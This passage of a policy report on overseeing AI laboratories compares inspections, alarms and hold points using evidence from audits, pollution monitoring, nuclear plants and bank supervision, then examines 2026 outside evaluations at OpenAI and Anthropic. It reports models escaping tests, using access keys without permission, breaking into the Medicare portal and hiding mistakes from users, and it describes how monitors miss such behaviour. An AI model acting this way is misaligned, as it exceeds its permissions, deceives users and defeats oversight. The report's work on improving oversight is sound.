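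Using both the alarm and weekly inspectors helps, but less in a short window. If the two work independently, together they catch 61 per cent of mistakes in 14 days and about 22 per cent in four. An inspector with a 30 per cent chance of catching a mistake each time needs seven inspections to reach 90 per cent, or almost two a day in a four-day window. Human inspectors would struggle to keep that up across a whole laboratory, but software that checks every change to a training plan might manage it. A hold point avoids the problem for the steps it covers, because any delay by the council also delays the irreversible step.

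### Whether small accidents give enough warning

A supporter of alarms could reply that the council's first warning will seldom come within a fortnight of an irreversible disaster. Small accidents are more common than large ones. In 1931 the American insurance official Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every serious workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. The laboratory should therefore have several small accidents before anything terrible happens, and the council can tighten its oversight once it knows what goes wrong. Waiting would also save the council from paying for elaborate patrols against dangers that may never appear.

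Small accidents are likely to come before an irreversible one if irreversible accidents are rare. If one AI accident in 100 is irreversible and the rest are small, the chance that at least ten small ones come first is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. But the share of irreversible accidents may rise as systems become more capable. If it reaches one in five, that chance falls to about 11 per cent. Small accidents may also have different causes from large ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe.

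The strongest evidence for the optimistic view is how much the companies changed after July 2026. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and announced new security rules (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It later required its strictest safeguards for all work with its Astra and cyber models, and kept a significant number of projects paused until they complied. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed.

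All this followed incidents that did limited damage, as the argument predicts. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another change, under which any OpenAI employee can flag misbehaviour by a model and ask the company to publish it. OpenAI's technical staff still decide whether to publish.

The companies responded less well to earlier and smaller signs. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the particular weakness its agents had used, but the agents found another within days. On 25 May, the company had discovered that a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county had used an access key without permission, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Twenty-five days later, an agent with an equally routine question about medical spending broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI told the public about the California case only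 in September. It has since said that it used to treat such behaviour largely as a research question, which may explain why a small accident in May did not lead to stricter controls in June.

Anthropic had acted on early signs but still missed the danger. After discarding the three days of training in February, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April and flagged more than a tenth of the environments for problems. It suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, though outsiders can hardly test that. But the work focused on training, and the breaches happened in tests, especially those built by other companies. Anthropic also says that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

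The nuclear industry had a similar failure. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed the reactor, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake could be much worse at full power, and recommended clearer instructions for operators. The company had still not passed on those instructions 18 months later, in March 1979, when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island and part of the reactor's core melted.

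It is too soon to know how well the 2026 changes work. Anthropic simulated its most worrying breach, which involved its Mythos 5 model. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models described the exercise as simulated. Its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, but a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

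A small accident is a warning only to people who learn about it and understand it. By the time Anthropic found its January breach, its models had already broken into three more organisations. Anthropic had first described those three breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it later withdrew that explanation after concluding that the models had dismissed good evidence that their targets were real. Future accidents may be harder to notice. Anthropic did not see its models try to conceal what they had done, but OpenAI found in July that some of its models were inserting instructions into summaries of their own work to hide mistakes from users.

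A government also cannot build everything it needs after the first serious accident. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said in August 2026 that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient. He called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and a clear government response "in place before the next major incident". His colleagues Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that building the institutions to govern very powerful AI will take years, so governments should start before such systems exist. A council that planned to learn from small accidents would still need inspectors to investigate the first one, and it would have to hire and train them while nothing seemed wrong.

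## What inspectors find and what they miss

Training inspectors before anything has gone wrong makes sense only if they can later find problems. The comparison of usable windows was based on an assumed 30 per cent chance that an inspector spots a mistake on each visit. Nobody has measured that chance at an AI laboratory, but researchers have measured how well inspection works in road building, pollution control and banking. There are also detailed inquiries into two disasters, at a nuclear plant and a bank, that developed while inspectors were watching.

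### Audits and complaints in 608 villages

One experiment tested a patrol and something close to an alarm side by side. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, and its officials could steal some of it by claiming for undelivered rocks or unearned wages.

Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of these projects. In villages that Olken chose at random, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

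Olken tested community participation separately. Officials had to account for the money at public meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head usually decides who gets one. In some villages his team sent out 300 or 500 invitations. In others it attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation and had the answers summarised at the meeting.

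To measure the theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. They also checked local prices and asked workers about their pay. They built four short test roads to learn how much sand and rock disappears when nobody steals any.

| What the village received | Spending missing without it | Spending missing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
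| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |
| The same, sent through neighbourhood heads | 25.2% | 27.8% |
| The same, sent through schools | 25.2% | 17.9% |

The audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Participation reduced it by two or three, which could easily be chance. (The starting figures differ because many villages in the participation comparison also faced audits.)

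Participation failed even though villagers were interested. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, and villagers filled in about 140 comment forms per meeting. But they mostly defended their own money. Invitations roughly halved the share of wages that went missing and had no effect on materials, which made up about two thirds of the cost. Olken suspects that villagers knew at least as much about the missing materials as about the missing wages. But a worker who complained about his wages might get them back, while one who complained about thin gravel would share a slightly better road with some 2,500 other adults.

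The effect of the forms also depended on who handed them out. Forms that schoolchildren took home reduced theft by about as much as the audits did. When neighbourhood heads, who belonged to the village government, handed them out, the answers were more favourable even though more money was missing, so the heads seem to have given them mainly to people who liked the project.

Both problems could arise at a joint laboratory. Staff would be quick to report unpaid overtime but less likely to report a missing test stop, because the engineer who reports it bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. A complaint system run by the laboratory's managers might collect mostly praise.

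The success of the audits is harder to apply to an AI laboratory. The auditors understood roads about as well as the builders did, and rocks are easy to count. Theft is deliberate, whereas the research leads may sincerely believe that the tests are unnecessary. The villagers were not whistleblowers inside a secretive organisation, so the experiment provides little evidence of how an engineer with a conscience would behave.

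Even so, the auditors seldom caught anyone stealing. They reported faults in 90 per cent of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders. Villages audited during construction did no better than those audited afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have been what reduced missing spending. The threat worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and missing spending there fell to an estimated 6 per cent. Voters could punish what the auditors reported, so the result supports combining patrols with public reporting more than it supports patrols alone.

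The audits also made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, perhaps because the auditors did not check who got the jobs. Likewise, if inspectors checked only test logs, research leads might save time on other work instead. Each audit cost about $335, nearly 4 per cent of an average project, but Olken estimates that each village still gained $245 overall.

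### Who pays the inspector, and who chooses the target

The road auditors worked for the central government, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that 29 per cent of these auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200, less than it usually cost to take the samples, so some auditors presumably did not take them.

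The rules already included the usual safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated.

The researchers changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements without notice, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

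Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, nobody can tell from the experiment how much each contributed. A council that copied only the central fund might get much less than the full effect.

The same researchers also tested how many inspections a regulator should make and who should choose the targets. Their second experiment covered 960 plants in Gujarat, inspected by the regulator's own staff. J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, reports in its summary *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that 481 plants received at least one extra inspection a year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the other three quarters. The regulator had to assign these extra inspections at random.

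*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which adding random visits more than doubled the number of plant inspections but raised compliance only slightly. The random visits caught fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. When the regulator chose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. From a model fitted to the experiment's data, the researchers estimate that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the regulator had poor information about who was polluting.

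This supports giving the joint laboratory's inspectors discretion over what to read. If good judgement raised their chance of finding the deleted test stops from 10 to 30 per cent, they and the engineers together would catch the deletion about 64 per cent of the time instead of 54. But while a pollution inspector can see which chimney is smoking, new inspectors at a laboratory would have little to guide them at first. Tips from staff could provide some of that guidance.

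### Days without monitoring

Inspectors who come on a fixed schedule tend to see the organisation at its best. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring sites measure particles in the air only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite observations to compare the air near these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

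At sites that measured pollution every sixth day, the air contained 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county was close to breaking the federal limit and almost vanished when its air had recently been good. Sites that measured every day showed no gap, and the gap at the other sites disappeared once their monitors were retired. Nothing in the weather follows a six-day cycle, so the most likely explanation is that people polluted less on days when pollution was measured. Local governments may have helped to coordinate this, since they were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning about bad air on a monitored day.

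Laboratory staff, too, would be most tempted to behave differently between visits when a training run was behind schedule or a model was close to failing a test.

Continuous monitoring removes the gap and may cost less than its frequency suggests. Zou cites official figures from 1993 that put a site's annual cost at about $21,000 for measurements every sixth day and $41,000 for daily ones, so six times as many measurements cost about twice as much. The cost of software that reads every change to a training plan would also rise more slowly than the number of checks, but the cost of sending people to sit in meetings would not. For meetings, unannounced visits are cheaper than constant attendance. The auditors in Gujarat similarly knew that one reading in five would be checked, but not which one.

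Continuous monitoring equipment helps only if it stays on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether local governments skip measurements when they expect bad air. They studied more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters that showed this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A laboratory could avoid scrutiny in the same way by taking its logging system down for maintenance, so the council should treat a gap in the logs as a reason to stop a run until somebody explains it.

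### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle moved. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and, over at least four years, corroded a hole about 15 centimetres deep in the steel beside the nozzle. At the hole, only the vessel's stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, held back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the lining could have burst within another 2 to 13 months of operation.

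The commission's resident inspectors at the plant had access to several clues while the hole was growing. From 1999 the filters in the plant's radiation monitors kept clogging with boric acid and rust, and workers had to change them far more often than usual. In April 2000 staff photographed reddish-brown deposits that had flowed from openings above the lid. The commission's inspector general found that a resident inspector had read the plant's internal report about the deposits that spring but had not recognised their importance.

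Part of the explanation is that many experts would have missed it too. Engineers knew that boric acid could corrode steel, but commonly believed it would dry out on a hot lid and do little harm. The Government Accountability Office added in its 2004 report that the commission inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer. The commission's own task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that its staff had failed to put together information they already had.

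The commission also had a late chance to act. Early in 2001 another plant found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, so the commission asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. The commission's staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the two sides agreed that it could run until 16 February. The inspector general concluded that the commission had agreed to this largely to spare the company expense, which the commission's chairman denied. FirstEnergy had supported its request with false statements about its earlier inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

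The hole was found because the commission had insisted on a particular inspection by a particular date, after a warning from another plant. This requirement worked much like a late hold point. Years of general access had not been enough, because nobody who saw the evidence knew what it meant. An AI laboratory's inspectors could make the same mistake if they were taught by the same people who taught the research leads and shared the leads' assumptions about which warning signs were harmless.

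### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors had already documented problems at Silicon Valley Bank when it failed on 10 March 2023. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings at the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks.

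In late 2021 supervisors found basic faults in the bank's tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals. In August 2022 they lowered its management rating and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement on the changes it had to make. The bank collapsed seven months later, before they had delivered the memorandum or lowered its rating for interest-rate risk, as they had planned to do.

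The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 it responded by changing its model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, which made the risk look smaller although the bonds were the same. The research leads could similarly change what counts as a dangerous result so that their model passed.

Barr's review gives several reasons for the delay. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and moved to a new group of supervisors, who had to get to know it. Staff also described pressure in the preceding years to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion and to reduce the burden on banks. Randal Quarles, who had led supervision for much of that time, disputed this account. Whatever the reason, supervisors kept documenting the problems when they might have forced the bank to fix them.

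An automatic rule did not help either. Since 1991, American law has required supervisors to restrict a bank whose capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital stayed above those levels because accounting rules let the bank ignore most of the losses on its bonds. The automatic pauses proposed for the joint laboratory could fail in the same way if they depended on a test that missed the danger.

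### Evidence that closer bank supervision works

Both disasters are famous because supervision failed. A bank that changes course after a private warning from its supervisor does not make the news, so studies that compare many banks give a better picture.

The Federal Reserve gives extra attention to the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank that gets extra attention in one district might not get it in another, where it would rank lower. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, uses this difference to compare similar banks. Those that received more attention had less risky loans, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

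In 1983 the federal office that supervised savings institutions in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff resigned rather than move. Examinations became much rarer for about two years. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) that institutions in those states then took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere, and that more of them failed.

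On-site inspections also reveal information that banks would rather withhold. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (2021), by Andrea Passalacqua and colleagues, examines inspections by the Bank of Italy, which chose its targets partly at random. After an inspection, banks admitted that more of their loans were going bad and lent less to struggling firms.

Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that supervision reduces ordinary risk-taking. They provide less evidence about rare catastrophes of a kind nobody has seen before, which the joint laboratory's council would fear most. Supervisors at a laboratory would also have far fewer past failures to learn from than bank supervisors have had.

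### How inspectors come to side with the inspected

An inspector who understands a problem may still go easy on it because of capture, and career incentives are one cause. If she hopes to work for the laboratory later, she has a reason not to annoy its managers, but she may also want to impress them with how much she can find. There is evidence for both. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But in a 2014 paper on the careers of bank regulators, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators moved to private firms when enforcement was strict. This fits the idea that banks pay for people who know the rules, and gives little support to the idea that they reward leniency.

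Daily contact can have a similar effect without any prospect of a job. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how it supervised banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks where they were stationed, and quoted one person as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

The New York Fed then hired more outspoken examiners, including Carmen Segarra, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months, citing poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding whether her finding was correct. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The recordings in effect became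 a fire alarm about the patrol itself when journalists broadcast parts of them and the public heard examiners discussing how gently to raise their concerns.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. Rotating inspectors should weaken their friendships with plant staff, but it also loses their knowledge of the plant, and there is little evidence that rotation works by itself. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from lying. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, offers some support for rotation. In nearly 17,000 factory audits, auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, though some of those factories may have improved.

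Outside review has better evidence behind it. The surprise checks in Gujarat were part of a package that worked, though nobody knows how much they contributed. State and federal examiners also take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed timetable, so each knows that the other will soon look at the same books. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. The paper attributed the difference partly to the states' concern for their local economies, and found no sign that examiners' hopes of a job in banking explained it. If the same is true of a joint laboratory, inspectors from the host country would probably be the most lenient, and the council should have people from other countries repeat some of their work.

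An organisation can get around the remedy that looks simplest, paying inspectors from a separate source, as air monitoring in China shows. Chinese cities used to run their own air monitors, and some officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In 2016 the central government handed the monitors to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began to buy other goods and services from the firm that monitored them. The chance that a city had such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent.

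After a city signed one of these contracts, its monitors recorded cleaner air, but satellites detected no change. The authorities also took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitor. City leaders young enough for promotion accounted for the increase in contracts, which suggests they were protecting their careers. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that the contracts undid at least 65 per cent of the reform's benefit in these cities.

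A fixed budget for the joint laboratory's inspectors would therefore not be enough. The treaty should also bar the laboratory, its contractors and the member governments from giving other work to an inspector's employer. This would seriously restrict private evaluation firms if they supplied the inspectors, since most of their possible customers are AI developers. Fisman and colleagues suspect that a similar ban in China would have discouraged firms from bidding for the monitoring contracts.

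### Not looking, not understanding and not acting

Alarms would help most with failures to look. Gujarat's auditors sent in readings without taking samples, and workers at a plant could have told the regulator that nobody had come. Factory staff could have reported that production went up on the days when American air monitors were off. They would have needed a reason to report it, and the Javanese villagers show how weak that reason can be when everybody shares the benefit. At the laboratory, an engineer could fix this kind of failure completely by telling the inspectors about the deleted test stops, if she were willing to.

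An alarm can also help inspectors who have the evidence but do not understand it, if somebody on the staff understands it better. At Davis-Besse, some employees knew that earlier inspections of the lid had been incomplete. If one of them had told the commission in the autumn of 2001, FirstEnergy would have lost its main argument for delay. A warning in the spring of 2000 might have exposed the corrosion almost two years earlier. But nobody at the plant knew about the hole, so nobody could have reported it. When staff and inspectors share a false belief, only a direct test will reveal the truth, as when engineers dug holes in the Indonesian roads. Staff may also be unaware of much of what worries people about advanced AI, because developers do not fully understand their own models.

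Alarms help least when an overseer already knows about a problem and does not act. One more private warning about Silicon Valley Bank would only have added to the 31 findings already on the list. Public warnings did not help either. In January 2023 an investor used the bank's own accounts to point out online that the losses on its bonds were about as large as its capital. The warning that finally forced action was a run by depositors, which destroyed the bank. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for about $100 billion more the next day.

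The bank's supervisors lacked a deadline that would take effect without a further decision. The council could set a deadline for fixing each serious problem inspectors found, and the affected work would stop automatically if the laboratory missed it. The research leads could then no longer gain by waiting, and the member governments would have to vote openly to let the run continue. But inspectors who knew that each finding might halt an expensive run could become reluctant to record any, so an outsider would have to check what they left out.

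## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see inside AI companies

During 2026, small teams of private evaluators examined unreleased models, records and code at several AI companies. This is the nearest thing so far to police-patrol oversight of an AI laboratory. Each company invited its evaluators and could bargain over what they would see and publish, and the results varied a good deal.

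### Four companies in one month

METR's Frontier Risk Report, the source of the earlier judgement about rogue deployments, covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also told METR how their staff used and monitored those models and how quickly the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the company decide which of its confidential information could be published, and then wrote the public report.

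The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved its confidential facts for publication, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and later dropped out. The companies could also remove or anonymise confidential facts, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

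METR openly acknowledges how much it depends on the companies' goodwill. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR accepts no payment for such work, but it did need the companies to invite it back.

This kind of exercise would probably have missed the two deleted test stops. METR relied largely on its own model tests and on what the companies told it, and managers who did not know about the deletion could not have mentioned it.

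### An outsider disputes a safety claim

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to confidential material. Its review, published in May, found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

Some of Anthropic's evidence came from an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative one in its summary. More broadly, METR objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research before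 fully automating it, and that Anthropic had overlooked this danger in its argument.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

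Private access seems to have helped METR's review. METR explains in an updated version that it also drew on material from an earlier review for Anthropic, including five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reader who saw only the published summary of the survey would probably not have noticed the miscounted answer. METR updated its review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so the criticism apparently had some effect.

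The case is good evidence that an outside expert can use private information to challenge a developer's reasoning in public. But it was a fairly easy test of independence, because the two sides agreed about the risk and nobody had to delay a model. METR later judged that Anthropic's August report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research, which was less comfortable for Anthropic.

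Council delegates who could not follow the argument in a review like the one in May might notice only that both documents called the risk very low. To act on the review, they would have to understand that the next model needed better evidence and ask for it before the next training run.

### Three weeks at OpenAI and an office at Anthropic

METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test how well the company monitored its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own.

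METR lists a similar exercise earlier in the year, when one of its staff also spent three weeks at Anthropic. In both cases the reviewers found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A resident inspector could have checked the fixes the following week.

Anthropic went much further in October, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

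METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models at Anthropic. The exclusion of architecture could matter a good deal, because the hard-to-read designs that worried Balesni at OpenAI are arguably a question of architecture. An evaluator at Anthropic might notice that a model was writing down less of its reasoning but not learn why.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than the ones METR accepted from OpenAI in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the GPT-5.6 Sol model, as the post disclosed at the top (METR, 2026). Anthropic seems to have needed some persuading, since Reuters had reported earlier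 in the same week that both companies wanted significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets.

Other evaluators get less from Anthropic, which is setting up three levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will itself pay for its work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide, Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Chinese cities had a similar relationship with the firms that measured their air, although there is no evidence that Faculty's ties to Anthropic have affected its judgement.

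### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for its actions. Within that run, METR can choose what to investigate. OpenAI and METR are still discussing a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.
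- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the safety tests that OpenAI runs after training. A second project early in 2027 should cover how the results affect decisions about release.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models as they work, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training.
- Apollo Research will check the four claims about scheming described earlier, and will publish two reports.

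Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI will pay Apollo and Goodfire. It reports that METR and Transluce will take no fee but may accept computing credits. Zvi thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Apollo's reported terms are the most detailed. Its team can read relevant code and training data and query copies of a model from partway through training, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to check because a damaging record may also contain a trade secret.

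The rules on talking to staff would make it harder for an engineer to report missing test stops. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If the engineer had not been chosen and approached Apollo herself, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so her employer would learn that she had come forward. If she had been chosen, Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

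Requiring confirmation is defensible, because it stops evaluators from publishing gossip, and the records of the run could confirm her story. Having to involve OpenAI first is worse, because it would make the evaluators almost useless as a channel for alarms.

The committee that oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation will see the full reports from OpenAI's evaluators and can talk to them directly. Publication may take longer, because the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before they appear, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw, which an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers had ignored their own safety plan.

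| Exercise | Evaluators and time | Access | Limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR at four companies, 16 February to 16 March | Best internal models, their raw reasoning, facts about use and monitoring | Any company could leave silently | No company approval of the report, but companies could remove confidential facts |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Escort on site, OpenAI's devices only | Broad summary, with redactions that evaluators could not disclose alone |
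| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced 15 October | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Relevant code, training data, unfinished models | Agreed models, periods, questions and staff | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the evidence |
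| METR at OpenAI | One assessment agreed, another under discussion | Unfinished models, training and monitoring records | One training run | After a disclosure period |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned | Selected models, safety tests and their results | Mainly tests after training | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Specialists in how models work internally | Models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers | Some findings |

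Under the reported terms, no evaluator can delay a training run. Evaluators can only report what they find and rely on others to act on it.

### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees, but critics quickly pointed out that these agreements do not provide it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate and gives each evaluator different terms. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed.

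Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff message one another. Zvi adds that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

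The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also think the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalls that shortly before he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made the pledge.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says its rules balance access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. The evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says they are getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

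According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Zvi finds this plausible but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

The critics are right that evaluators who cannot read internal messages or talk freely to colleagues do not have the access an employee has. It is less clear that OpenAI has broken its promise, because it calls these agreements a first phase. Apollo likewise describes its own pilot as an ambitious first step, though it believes that a truly independent evaluation needs employee-level access, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

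OpenAI's worry about secrets has some basis. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for models that were already public, and had later probed its computer systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It also protects information using six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its own staff (METR 2026).

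Security is a good reason for OpenAI to keep evaluators on company devices. It also gives some reason for the list of approved staff, since an employee might reveal a secret unrelated to the assessment, but that reason is weaker. Anthropic, which has similar secrets and rivals, had given METR much wider access a month earlier, which makes the security explanation less convincing.

### More than six people can read

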